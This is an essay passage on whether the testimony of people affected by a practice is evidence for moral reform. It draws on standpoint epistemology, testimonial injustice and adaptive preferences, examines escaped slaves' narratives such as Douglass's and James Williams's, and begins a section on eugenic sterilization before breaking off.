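# Testimony of affected people as evidence for or against moral reform

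## Why affected people might know better, and why they might not

A moral reform claim is a claim that an accepted practice is wrong and should end, or that society should impose a new practice because it is right. People are affected if the practice or its reform directly changes their body, liberty, status or livelihood. The best-known historical cases give mixed evidence on whether their testimony would have distinguished good reforms from bad ones. Escaped slaves testified against slavery, and they were right. The doctors and legislators who introduced eugenic sterilization hardly listened to the patients they sterilized, and did great wrong. But many women campaigned against giving women the vote. Believing the people affected would have led to the right conclusion about slavery and might have prevented the sterilizations, but it would not have given a clear answer about women's suffrage.

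### Facts, feelings and verdicts

Affected people can testify about what happens under a practice, how it feels (including whether they are content with it), and whether it is just. Someone who is reliable on one of these may be unreliable on another.

In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) describes teaching philosophy in a men's prison in south-east England, where a prisoner remarked that in several years the prison had never offered him a boiled egg, and that this was a real injustice. After years of prison meals, he could hardly be mistaken about the lack of eggs. He did not say that going without them was humiliating; Chamberlain supplied that feeling by trying to imagine a long sentence. Whether the lack of eggs was unjust depends partly on things that eating there would not by itself have taught him, such as whether the kitchen could boil eggs safely on a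 large scale. Chamberlain nevertheless believed him, even about the injustice, while admitting to being unable to explain exactly what the injustice consisted in.

The mismatch can run the other way. A person can describe a practice accurately, down to the pain, and call it just.

### Reasons to give affected people more weight

Many effects of a practice are invisible to the people who defend it. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, imagines a contractor without disabilities who must make a city block accessible, and asks whether the contractor knows what the block needs as well as a disabled resident who has run into the obstacles. Chamberlain adds that harms accumulate, so an act that looks trivial to an outsider may add to a hundred others, and only the person affected has experienced them all.

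People who benefit from a practice have a motive to excuse it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that unaccountable power corrupts moral reasoning, because people who can enforce their wishes find it hard to tell what they want from what is right. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes her example of Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who opposed slavery and accepted that universal human rights condemned it, but wanted emancipation to be gradual. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantation economy would collapse, and that the former masters could teach freed slaves to handle freedom responsibly. His principle was sound, but the facts he imagined all supported delay, and an enslaved person had no motive to imagine them.

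Tam doubts that this kind of bias explains as much as Anderson thinks. On Tam's account, Britons arguably understood widely that slavery was wrong long before the campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, but shared expectations bound up with national honor kept them from acting. If so, the testimony of the enslaved had less moral error to correct, though it could still make people less willing to tolerate a wrong they already recognized.

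Another ground is testimonial injustice, Fricker's name for the wrong a speaker suffers when a hearer, out of prejudice, believes the speaker less than the evidence warrants (*Testimonial Injustice*, 2007). In the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity and works through stereotypes (*Epistemic Injustice*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On Fricker's view, judging credibility is a kind of perception, so the prejudiced hearer sees an unreliable person from the start, rather than weighing the evidence and then discounting it. The stock example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black defendant who is telling the truth.

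Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads hearers to believe a speaker less than the evidence supports. Correcting it means believing the speaker as much as the evidence supports, but no more. This correction gives no reason to trust an affected person more than an equally well-placed witness who faces no prejudice. Still, hearers rarely know how prejudiced they are, so those who suspect they believe a speaker too little should err on the side of believing them.

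Demanding reasons can do similar damage. As Chamberlain points out, people often feel that something is wrong before they can say why. A hearer who believes only what the speaker can justify on the spot will reject true reports along with false ones. Sodoma similarly argues that hearers should try to understand testimony of oppression by empathizing with the speaker, but should not make understanding it a condition of accepting it.

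### Standpoint theory and its critics

Standpoint theorists make a stronger claim, that being powerless can itself be a source of knowledge the powerful tend to lack. Toole separates two versions of this claim that earlier writers ran together. The first concerns social location. People who live under a disadvantage tend to have more evidence about it, and may develop better habits of attention. The second concerns a standpoint, which is an understanding of a social arrangement that disadvantaged people can reach through experience and shared reflection. People don't gain a standpoint just by belonging to a group. They have to achieve it through consciousness-raising, which Toole compares to the training of an expert, and which outsiders can also go through. On this account, marginalization is necessary but not sufficient for the advantage in evidence, and neither necessary nor sufficient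 for the standpoint.

The case of Carmita Wood shows that affected people may have to work out how to understand a wrong before they can testify to it. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) takes the case from Fricker. Wood, an administrator at Cornell University, quit after eight years because an eminent scientist kept molesting her. When a claims investigator asked why she had left, she didn't know how to describe the episodes and said her reasons were personal. The investigator's office denied her unemployment benefits. The concept of sexual harassment did not yet exist. Women with similar experiences worked it out together, and after that anyone could use it. The case is awkward for anyone who collects testimony, because Wood knew what had happened and how it felt, yet an investigator who trusted her answer would have learned nothing about the molestation.

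The philosopher Lidal Dror is a prominent critic of the stronger claims. In *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation*, Dror (2021) accepts that the oppressed may have some advantages, but argues that ideology can distort their view of their own situation, so understanding oppression requires theory that goes beyond their present views. In a later article, which Walter and Mossner (2026) quote at length in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Dror argues that the advantages come from evidence and motivation, both of which people who are not oppressed can in principle acquire.

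To isolate what experience adds, Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who knows practically everything a person who isn't Black can know about anti-Black oppression in the United States, but does not know how it feels. Dror argues that giving her the feeling would hardly improve her grasp of how racism works, because the truth of most claims about oppression depends on how some people treat others, whatever anyone feels about it. Dror makes an exception for claims that do depend on feeling, such as the claim that a particular experience was hurtful.

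Walter and Mossner reply that the exception is large. Whether a comment or a touch is harassment or flirtation depends partly on how its target experiences it, and no checklist of outward signs covers every case. Someone who has learned from testimony that groping and catcalling are harassment will still be unsure about a look that lingers a moment too long. Walter and Mossner also argue that Jane could in principle work out the mathematics alone if mathematicians stopped sharing their results, but would have no other way to learn what she lacks if Black people stopped sharing their experience.

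Vanello defends a narrower claim. He concedes that outsiders can justify beliefs about oppression, spot subtle instances and recognize it in new settings. But he argues that they cannot understand in the same way what it is to rebuild a sense of oneself as a person who has suffered this wrong, and that the pain of rebuilding is part of what makes the act wrong.

The dispute matters less for moral reform than it first appears. Jane has a complete record because Dror stipulates one. Real reformers never have one, and much of what they can consult comes from affected people. So even if the advantage is only contingent, a legislator who has not asked them is missing evidence. Walter and Mossner's argument is strongest where the harm lies largely in how people experience their treatment, and much weaker where an outsider can see it plainly. Chamberlain, who favors deference, counts chattel slavery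 among the cases in which outsiders can easily understand much of the injustice. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* offers a more modest rule that holds whichever side is right. Someone who knows only which group each available speaker belongs to should seek out evidence from the oppressed, because membership is a sign, though an imperfect one, of relevant experience.

### Reasons for caution

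Affected people have a stake in the answer, which can bias even honest testimony by influencing which facts they notice and how much weight they give them. This is also true of people who would lose from reform, such as a planter who would lose his labor force. The philosopher David Borman, whom Chamberlain discusses, holds that everyone has a privileged view of their own interests and that moral deliberation should include everybody with something at stake, which would admit the planter on the same footing as the slave.

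Chamberlain answers that it depends on which group is marginalized. Suppose men complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs, and the women disagree. Chamberlain would trust the women, because they know how the change fits into a longer history of injustice, while the men may be distressed mainly because they are not used to losing. That seems right in this example, but it requires already knowing which group is marginalized, and the parties to a dispute over reform often disagree about that. Even for Chamberlain, evidence that a speaker is acting from malice or prejudice can defeat the duty to defer.

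The people who end up speaking for an affected group may also have little in common with its worst-affected members beyond belonging to the same group. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò points out in The Philosopher that access to the rooms where people make decisions is itself a social advantage, and that people often gain it through some earlier advantage.

Reports of contentment may reflect adaptive preferences, which form when people with narrow options come to accept or want whatever others allow them. Jon Elster gave the idea its classic treatment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named for the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, the change is unconscious and not chosen. The economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by reported satisfaction because people in lasting deprivation limit their desires to what seems feasible and take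 pleasure in small mercies, so their answers understate how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, in a village without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government program encouraged them to see it as bad.

A reformer who uses the idea of adaptive preferences carelessly can win every argument by accepting affected people's complaints and dismissing their contentment as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing disabled people's reports of good lives in this way. Everyone's preferences adjust to circumstance, and the adjustment alone does not show that anything has gone wrong. A critic needs some independent reason to think the circumstance is bad, and the argument then rests on that reason. Chamberlain cites supporting evidence that people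 who do not know anyone with Down syndrome typically underestimate how good life with it can be. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the concept but warns against concluding that people with adaptive preferences cannot choose for themselves, since many are making sensible compromises when their options are poor.

Fear distorts testimony in a simpler way. People who depend on a master, a husband or an asylum superintendent know they may be punished for complaining, and neighbors and relatives can punish them too. The bias is at least predictable, since fear suppresses complaints and inflates praise where the powerful favor a practice. A complaint made at real risk therefore deserves more belief than the same complaint made from a safe distance, and praise within the master's hearing deserves very little. Testimony is weak evidence if the witness would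 have said the same thing had the truth been otherwise, and a dependent person might well profess contentment either way. When the listener is a reformer with favors to hand out, the pressure is instead to criticize the practice.

### Rawls's disinterested judge

One response to the influence of self-interest and fear is to rely on the judgment of people who are not subject to them. The American philosopher John Rawls took this approach early in his career, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He proposed collecting the moral judgments of people well placed to judge, then looking for principles that would reproduce those judgments case by case. He presumed that if reasonable moral principles exist, the ones found this way should at least come close to them. This method competes directly with giving extra weight to the testimony of affected people, though it excludes them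 less completely than a summary suggests.

Rawls's competent judge has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, and reasons with an open mind and an eye on their own biases. The judge also has "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict. Direct experience of those interests is the first test of such knowledge. Since nobody can experience everything, the second is the ability to imagine what an interest means to the people who have it, without taking one's own preferences as the measure. From such judges Rawls accepts only "considered" judgments, which meet seven conditions:

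1. The judge is immune from the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the judgment. Nobody will punish the judge for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
4. A careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
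5. The judge feels certain of the judgment.
6. The judgment is stable, in that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
7. The judge reaches it without consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls requires that a judge neither risk harm nor stand to gain from the judgment, because fear and partiality are recognized obstructions to justice. These conditions bar an enslaved person, who stands to gain freedom and risks a whipping, from judging slavery, and they also bar the slaveholder. Barring slaveholders was the bigger exclusion in practice, since they sat in legislatures and slaves did not. Affected people can still testify, because Rawls also requires a fair hearing. A legislature that authorized sterilization without listening to patients fails that requirement, even if its members were disinterested.

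In the same paper, Rawls calls it a mark of ideology to define moral competence by race, class or institutional group. This counts against every assembly that excluded people for being black or female. It counts equally against giving a verdict more weight simply because of the speaker's group, though Toole could accept that point, since on Toole's view a standpoint takes work and is open to outsiders. Rawls also requires a normal level of intelligence. He asks for no more than that, but he explains intelligence as the ability that intelligence tests are designed to measure, and such a threshold would have disqualified many of the patients whom officials sterilized as "feeble-minded."

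Rawls wanted the procedure to start from easy, familiar cases, so that the principles behind them could later guide the difficult ones. Under its stability condition, if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest do not know, none of their judgments counts. A society arguing over reform is often in something like that state. Giving more weight to the judgments of affected people would at least produce an answer in that case, provided that they agree with one another.

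## Escaped slaves as witnesses in the abolition debate

In the slave states of the American South, neither slaves nor free Black people could testify against whites in court, as the white abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison explained in his preface to *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845). A court therefore could not convict an overseer of killing a slave if only Black people had seen it. Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became the most famous Black abolitionist, described such a killing. On the plantation where he spent part of his childhood, an overseer named Austin Gore started to whip a slave called Demby, who ran into a creek and refused to come out. Gore called him three times and then shot him. The witnesses were slaves, who could neither sue nor testify, and no court investigated. Years later, after white apprentices beat Douglass badly in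 a crowded Baltimore shipyard, a magistrate refused to act unless a white man came forward to testify.

In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast episode from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson describes "endless volumes" in which slaveholders claimed that slaves were perfectly content. Slaveholders argued that slaves were even better off than wage workers in the North, because an owner would not turn them out when the price of cotton fell. Slaves knew best whether they were content but were least able to contradict the claim.

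### Getting a story into print

Escaped slaves could tell the public what they could not tell a Southern court. Sekora, in *Black Message/White Envelope*, counts nearly 100 narratives that came out separately, as broadsides, pamphlets or books, between about 1760 and 1863. Abolitionist periodicals printed well over 400 shorter accounts from about 1830 on, some only a paragraph long. (The interviews that government workers conducted with former slaves in the 1930s are a separate and much larger collection.)

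The early narrators rarely controlled their own stories. Briton Hammon dictated his 1760 narrative, which scholars usually consider the first by an American slave, to an editor. In the preface Hammon promises to "only relate Matters of Fact" and leaves it to readers of higher station to draw the lessons. A young white man's account of captivity among Indians, published in Boston the same year, has almost the same sentence but gives his youth as the excuse. John Marrant's editor admitted in 1785 that he had kept Marrant's ideas but not his language. According to Sekora, Olaudah Equiano was the first narrator to write his own book, in 1789. In the preface Equiano petitioned the British Parliament to abolish the slave trade and offered his life story as evidence.

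Readers in Boston or London could not easily check escaped slaves' narratives, so editors had white people vouch for them. The historian John Blassingame's *Introduction to Volume One* describes how this worked for Moses Roper, a former North Carolina slave. Roper's editor quoted letters of introduction from American abolitionists. Roper himself added that his former master and other slaveholders could read the book and contradict any part of it. Exposing the story to people who know the facts and want to refute it is a better test than a character reference.

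Testifying was also dangerous, because a fugitive who named his master told the master where to look for him. Many agreed to talk only if the editor hid their names, and some editors waited to publish until the narrator had reached Canada. Other editors changed the names of people and places or cut them down to initials, knowing that this made the account harder to verify and that readers would believe it less.

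Requiring escaped slaves to have a white sponsor was partly testimonial injustice, since white travelers who praised slavery did not have to bring references. But there was also reason to ask for proof because a slave's narrative could be invented. In 1836 *Memoirs of Archy Moore* appeared anonymously as the life of a slave, and reviewers could not decide whether it was true. The following year Richard Hildreth, a white historian and abolitionist, admitted that he had made it up.

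### James Williams

The next scandal involved a real slave. In early 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society published the *Narrative of James Williams*, which the poet John Greenleaf Whittier had taken down from a fugitive newly arrived from Pennsylvania. Williams said that he had been a faithful servant in Virginia, and that his master had taken him to Alabama with some 200 other slaves, promising to bring him home, but had left him there under a violent, hard-drinking overseer. He said he had escaped overland through the Deep South after several years.

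According to Wingert's *A "Doubtful Character"*, the editor of the *Alabama Beacon*, a newspaper in the county where Williams had set his story, replied that no slaveholder of that name had recently moved there and that there was no record of 200 slaves arriving. Wingert adds that some abolitionists stood by Williams. One, writing as "Memento" in Garrison's newspaper, *The Liberator*, complained that Northerners would believe nothing about slavery until they saw it themselves, and had decided never to go and look. This was true of many Northerners, but it didn't make Williams's story true. According to Blassingame, the society's executive committee checked his names with knowledgeable Southerners, almost all of whom disputed them. In November 1838 the committee declared his statements "wholly false" and withdrew the book from sale.

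The retraction also went too far. In 2014 the researcher Hank Trent published a new edition that identified Williams as Shadrach Wilkins, who had been a slave in Essex County, Virginia. Officials there implicated him in a plot to poison a neighboring slaveholder. They hanged two other slaves, and his owner sold him to Alabama. He escaped in October 1835 and joined a white con man named James B. White, who would "sell" him, help him escape, and sell him again somewhere else. The scheme ended in Baltimore in April 1836, when Williams confessed to a slave trader who had just bought him. He went back into slavery, was sold again in New Orleans, and escaped in January 1837 by posing as a waiter on a Mississippi steamboat. When he told his story to Whittier, he changed the names, the counties and the date of his escape, and left out the poisoning case and the swindles.

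Williams had good reasons to lie that had nothing to do with whether slavery was cruel. He needed to hide from the law and his owners. He also needed help from abolitionists, and Wingert argues that he understood they would be moved more by an obedient servant betrayed by his master than by a man officials suspected of poisoning. Fear pushes a slave in front of his master to defend slavery, but Williams was under pressure to please its opponents. Even so, parts of the book seem to have come from his life, including the weeks he spent in hiding without hearing a human voice. A reader who believed every page would have been wrong about Williams, and the committee was also wrong to reject the whole account. Checking names with Southerners could reveal that a name was false, but not whether the person using it was an impostor or a slave in hiding.

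### Weld's witnesses

Theodore Weld, an abolitionist organizer, learned from the Williams affair. In 1839 he published *American Slavery As It Is*, a compilation that relied mostly on white witnesses, many of them slaveholders. He worked with his wife, Angelina Grimké, and her sister Sarah. The sisters came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina and also gave testimony. The three searched thousands of Southern newspapers for what slaveholders said about their slaves when they were not arguing about slavery.

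Advertisements for runaways were the most damaging evidence against slavery. An owner who wanted a slave back had to describe the slave accurately, including any scars, brands, missing teeth or iron collar. In an 1838 notice, the North Carolina slaveholder Micajah Ricks wrote that he had recently burned the missing woman's face with a hot iron, trying to make the letter M. He had no motive to invent this, since a false description would have made her harder to find.

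Weld chose such sources because Northern readers would believe them. Those readers trusted slaveholders over slaves partly out of prejudice, but the advertisements were also excellent evidence. A slave might exaggerate a branding, and a visitor might call a plantation happy out of politeness, but owners would hardly have printed these descriptions if their slaves had been unmarked. The advertisements described the woman's face, but they left out the slaves' own views, including how she judged the man who had burned it.

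Weld also wanted the testimony he collected to leave out judgment. Blassingame quotes his rule that testimony concerns "matters of fact, not matters of opinion," and that a witness should not characterize a course of conduct. In its call for further accounts, the society asked about the kinds and quantity of food, the number of meals, the hours of work, the treatment of the sick and the methods of punishment. Contributors whom the committee did not know had to supply references. These rules were sensible after the Williams affair, and they separated fact from opinion, which are easily confused. But they also assumed that readers who had the facts could reach the moral verdict themselves and did not need to hear it from slaves.

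### Douglass and the people who doubted him

Douglass ran into the same assumption when he began lecturing for the abolitionists in 1841. HKU's *Frederick Douglass and the Abolitionists* includes a passage from his second autobiography, *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), in which he recalled that many people came out of curiosity to hear "what a negro could say in his own cause." The chairman would introduce him as a piece of Southern property and assure the audience that it could speak. His white colleagues wanted him only to tell his story. One of them, John Collins, told him to provide the facts and leave the philosophy to them.

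*Douglass, Frederick* (Finkenbine, 2000), an entry in the *American National Biography*, describes how Douglass soon moved from simple accounts of his life to a critique of slavery and Northern racial prejudice. As he got better at this, some listeners began to doubt that he had ever been a slave. Some white abolitionists worried that he would lose his effect on audiences and advised him to speak more haltingly. One thought it "better to have a little of the plantation" in his speech. Douglass could become more credible as a former slave only by seeming less able to judge slavery.

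Listeners who doubted that Frederick Douglass had been a slave had some reason beyond prejudice, because he was withholding the details a careful listener would want to know. For four years he did not say in public where he came from or who had owned him, since his owner could have used the information to recapture him. In London in 1846 he recalled that people had taken him for an educated free Black man whom the abolitionists had sent out to revive a faltering cause.

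Frederick Douglass answered with his *Narrative*, which he wrote in the winter of 1844–45 and published in May 1845. It opened with his portrait and signature, followed by letters from the white abolitionists Garrison and Wendell Phillips. Unlike most fugitives, he gave the real names of his owners, the overseers and the plantations. He then mailed a copy to his former master, Thomas Auld. He was no longer safe in the United States after this, and he left for a lecture tour of Ireland and Britain. The book sold more than 4,500 copies by September and at least 30,000 by 1853.

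The sponsors' letters reassured some British reviewers but helped less than one might expect. The *New York Tribune*'s reviewer, who liked the book, thought Garrison's preface so overwrought that it made Douglass look temperate by comparison. A reviewer for the *Religious Spectator* refused to read the book because of the people behind it, and changed his mind only after hearing how well Douglass lectured. Isaac Nelson, an abolitionist in Belfast, doubted until he met Douglass that anyone who had grown up in slavery could have written it. Douglass's eloquence had made Americans suspect that he had never been a slave, but it convinced others that he had written his own book.

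Douglass's best witness was an opponent, A. C. C. Thompson of Delaware. In late 1845, apparently at Auld's prompting, Thompson wrote a long attack on the *Narrative* for the *Delaware Republican*, calling the book false from beginning to end. He had known Douglass as a slave, remembered him as unlearned and rather ordinary, and did not believe he could have written it. He also defended the character of several of the white men in the book, including Auld and Gore. The letter therefore confirmed that Douglass had been a slave in Maryland and that these men existed. Douglass thanked Thompson for this confirmation and printed the letter in the second Irish edition.

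Thompson tried again with letters from Auld and Auld's neighbors. Auld denied flogging Douglass and complained that Douglass had left out Auld's promise to free him at 25. The neighbors said Auld treated his servants more like an indulgent father than a master. But Blassingame records that other white Marylanders supported Douglass. One, a relative of the family that owned the plantation, had made inquiries and believed Douglass's statements were true.

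Neither side was neutral about how Auld had treated Douglass, and Auld's neighbors had little reason to tell a newspaper that he was cruel. But they did not dispute that Auld had owned him. Historians have since checked many of the book's details. The Frederick Douglass Papers' *Chapter II*, an annotated text of one chapter, matches two of the four enslaved sailors Douglass named to the plantation's own records. It also corrects some of his details. Douglass wrote that Colonel Edward Lloyd kept three to four hundred slaves on his home plantation, but an 1824 record lists 181. He remembered an overseer called Severe and remarked that the name suited him, but the man spelled it Sevier. Douglass made these errors writing about a place he had left as a boy some twenty years earlier. Sekora reports that historians dismissed the slave narratives for decades after the Civil War and began to change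 their minds only after the Second World War. They then compared the narratives with documents from the era of slavery and found them reliable on the whole.

### Why slaves said they were content

The *Narrative* also explains why most slaves, when asked, would say they were well treated. Colonel Lloyd owned so many people that he did not recognize them all, and many of them did not know him by sight. Douglass repeats a story in which Lloyd met one of them on the road and asked whom he belonged to and how he was treated. The man said that he belonged to Colonel Lloyd, who did not treat him well and worked him too hard, but gave him enough to eat, such as it was. Two or three weeks later, the overseer told the man that he was being sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. He was chained and taken away from his family for good.

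Douglass told this as a story that people repeated about Lloyd, and did not claim to have seen it. Even if some details were wrong, slaves who believed that a stranger on the road might be the owner, or might report to him, had reason to praise their masters to every stranger. Owners also sent spies to question them, a practice that Sekora describes as well. According to Douglass, slaves learned that "a still tongue makes a wise head," and almost all told anyone who asked that they were content and their masters kind.

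This is an extreme interviewer effect, a change in answers caused by who is asking. It makes slaves' claims to be content nearly useless as evidence, since they would have made them under any master. The man on the road complained to Lloyd only because he did not recognize him. Lloyd could learn more from that complaint than from any number of compliments from slaves who knew who he was.

Fear was only one reason slaves spoke well of their masters. Douglass wrote that when he was a slave, people often asked him whether his master was kind, and he could not remember ever saying no. He did not consider this a plain lie, because he measured his master's kindness against that of other slaveholders. The slaves on Lloyd's plantation called Mr. Hopkins, who whipped them but seemed to take no pleasure in it, a good overseer. Douglass also described slaves quarreling over whose master was better,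 as people everywhere take pride in what is theirs. Even a researcher whom the slaves did not fear would have misunderstood them when they called Hopkins good, unless the researcher also asked what a bad overseer was like.

Douglass described how slaves sang loudly in the woods on their way to the main plantation to collect the monthly food allowance. Outsiders could take this for happiness. He later heard in the songs "a testimony against slavery," but he wrote that as a slave he had been "within the circle" and had not grasped their deep meaning, even though they made him cry. This fits Toole's distinction between living under an injustice and having a standpoint on it, since the songs moved Douglass before he had the distance to understand them. It also means that even a slave who could safely give an interviewer a moral verdict on slavery might not yet have formed one.

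In a lecture in Rochester, New York, on December 1, 1850 (in *Frederick Douglass Discusses Slavery*), Douglass criticized people who brought back reports of happy slaves. On the platform, he questioned an imaginary Presbyterian minister who had gone South to preach and stayed with a slaveholder. Slaves had waited on the minister, but he had slept in the great house and had never spent time in the slave quarters. Douglass dismissed him and observed that reports of contentment always came from slaveholders or their friends.

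He also contrasted the slaves with the Irish, whose condition defenders of slavery often called worse. Irish people could hold meetings, print newspapers, send petitions and leave, while slaves could do none of these things. Asking slaves what they thought of their enslavement, he said, was like asking the dead: "There comes no voice from the enslaved." Audiences would have to imagine how they would feel in the slave's place.

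Taken literally, this was an exaggeration, since fugitives had been publishing for decades and the speaker had been a slave himself. But it was close to true of the roughly three million people still in slavery. They had not chosen the fugitives to speak for them, and the fugitives could not say from experience how all of them felt. The remedy Douglass offered his audience was close to the imaginative sympathy that Rawls asked of a competent judge. Condorcet had also imagined the lives of slaves and had found reasons to delay abolition, but fugitives' testimony helped people to imagine those lives accurately.

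### Anderson on argument and resistance

In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson thinks that the history of abolition shows how little moral argument accomplishes when the people it concerns have no part in it. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to human equality before God, but slaveholders disputed what those principles required in practice. Asking slaveholders to put themselves in the slave's place led to the same dispute. Making principles and judgments consistent didn't help much either, because white abolitionists shared some of their opponents' authoritarian, biblical and racist premises, and a person could reason consistently from those premises and still defend slavery.

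Anderson thinks "contention" was missing, her word for the ways in which people reject the rules others impose on them. It includes complaint and argument, but also acts that stop the rules from working normally. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that slaves walked off plantations without a pass, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. Above all, a steady stream of slaves escaped to the North, while no such stream of free workers went South asking to be enslaved. Anderson calls this incredibly powerful evidence against the claim that slaves were better off, and she is right. Running away was dangerous and often meant leaving family behind, so people did not do it to please an audience. The owners' advertisements also confirmed the escapes, so no one had to rely on a fugitive's word.

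Black abolitionists' participation also changed what the movement asked for. As Tam reports the argument, white abolitionists tended to see the wrong of slavery as cruelty and material want, and thought whites owed slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them, demanding dignity and full political and legal rights. After emancipation, whites saw freed people's refusal to work long hours on plantations as a sign of laziness. Freed people were growing food for their own families, recovering from injuries and avoiding having a boss, an ambition that whites admired in each other. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, makes the general claim that such biases are more likely to be corrected when all the affected parties can help design and interpret new social arrangements.

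This account claims that judgments about slavery were more reliable when slaves helped form them. It also makes a causal claim, that slaves' part in the struggle is what changed society's mind. Tam objects mainly to the causal claim. The people who founded the British society against the slave trade, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were mostly white Britons, and slaves in the colonies did not take part directly or on equal terms. Tam calls this at best a representation of slaves, rather than slaves contending for themselves.

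Other historical accounts give slaves a larger part in abolition. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits the revival of British abolitionism in the early nineteenth century to persistent activists at home and to resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic. Anderson also gives evidence that resistance in the French Caribbean and the American South led authorities to grant slaves some rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and the right to complain formally about abuse. Tam may still be right that the movement in Britain was not the equal contest Anderson describes. But even if slaves' testimony had changed no votes in Parliament, people who listened to it would have been better informed about slavery than those who did not.

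A more general objection is that Anderson's account does not help groups who cannot speak. Animals, infants and future generations will never organize mass resistance. If that were the only way to correct the bias of the powerful, the treatment of these groups could never improve, yet legislatures have passed laws against cruelty to animals and children. The objection counts against the claim that contention is necessary for moral progress, which one country's path out of slavery could not have established anyway. A more modest claim survives it: conclusions about a group deserve less confidence when the group could have spoken but was not allowed to. Anderson compares participation to a double-blind trial, which makes a result more trustworthy without guaranteeing that it is true.

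Slaves could speak, but most had no safe way to address the public. Reform therefore depended on other people using imagination and argument, as it does for groups that cannot speak at all. Anderson distrusts these methods, but no others are available when the affected people are silent. Abolitionists therefore had reason to check what they imagined against whatever slaves managed to say or do.

In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson credits the British abolitionists with inventing the modern social movement, but says that movements are not progressive in themselves, since the same petitions, slogans and local chapters work for any cause. To decide when to trust contention, she suggests asking whether a movement is speaking truth to power. That question was easy to answer for people who could legally be owned, but it is much harder when both sides of a dispute say they are the powerless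 one.

### What a reader of 1845 would have concluded

On May 27, 1845, Wendell Phillips proposed that the New England Anti-Slavery Society recommend Douglass's *Narrative* to everyone who believed that slaves were well treated, happy, ignorant of their right to freedom, or in need of preparation for it. Someone who held all four beliefs would have had to give up most of them if they decided to give real weight to escaped slaves' testimony.

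The belief that slaves were well treated was the hardest to defend. By 1845 a reader could consult dozens of accounts by people who had lived in different states under different owners, and who described whippings, hunger and the sale of relatives. Williams had shown that a narrator might invent much of his story, but the evidence of mistreatment did not depend on any single account, and slaveholders' own advertisements supported it. The law made this treatment worse because slaves could not accuse their owners in court, which left owners with little to restrain them.

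It was harder to judge from the narratives whether slaves were happy, because people who risked their lives to escape may have hated slavery more than those who stayed. Most successful fugitives also came from states near the North. Douglass, for example, came from Maryland, where slavery was generally thought to be mildest. Slaves in Alabama or Mississippi had more to complain of and a much smaller chance of telling anyone. These two biases worked in opposite directions, and a reader could not have said exactly how they balanced. But the evidence that slaves were happy was almost worthless, since it came from masters, their guests, and slaves whose owners could sell them for giving the wrong answer.

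Slaveholders were affected people too, because abolition threatened their livelihood. But a reader who gave more weight to the judgment of people with more to lose would have ranked a planter's income below another person's liberty, body and children.

The masters' behavior is evidence about whether slaves knew they had a right to freedom. Douglass told his Rochester audience that Southerners kept slaves from learning to read because they knew an educated slave would be discontented. That does not prove that every slave already had a worked-out view of their rights, and Douglass admitted that as a slave he had not understood even the slaves' songs. But slaveholders who really believed that slaves would endorse their situation would have had no reason to fear letting them read.

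Many people who already disliked slavery still favored gradual emancipation, so the testimony would have changed the most minds among them on whether slaves needed preparation for freedom. Douglass alone could not settle that question, because even his admirers called him extraordinary. The other fugitives were better evidence. They had gone from slavery to earning their own living without years of instruction from their former masters, and a reader in Boston or New York could meet some of them.

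## Sterilization patients and families who were not heard

Eugenic sterilization was surgery that state institutions performed to stop people from having children, on the theory that the children would inherit their parents' defects. Eugenicists counted epilepsy, insanity and low intelligence among these defects, and many added poverty, prostitution and crime. *In the Letters of an ‘Imbecile,’ the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics* (Undark, 2017) reports that 32 American states forcibly sterilized about 60,000 poor or disabled people under eugenic laws. *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization* (Lira and Stern, 2014) puts California's share at about 20,000, far more than any other state's.

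Supporters considered sterilization a humane and scientific reform. The newer operations did not require castration, and Paul Popenoe emphasized in *The Progress of Eugenic Sterilization* that they worked "without unsexing" patients. Popenoe was a leading figure in the Human Betterment Foundation, a private group in Pasadena, California, that campaigned for sterilization. Slate (2015) describes a 1938 pamphlet in which the foundation told readers with moral qualms that the practice was widespread, saved a lot of money, and had the approval of patients' families.

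The humane part of the argument for sterilization depended on what would otherwise happen to the patient. In DocsTeach's *Statement of Evidence before Board of Directors from Dr. A.S. Priddy* (1924), Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, sets out the choice for Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old patient. She could leave and earn her own living if the Colony sterilized her; otherwise, he saw no alternative to keeping her in custody for the thirty years in which she could bear children. Many people might accept an operation on those terms, but Priddy presented the long custody as if it followed from her condition, when it was his own side's policy.

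### A label that disqualified the speaker

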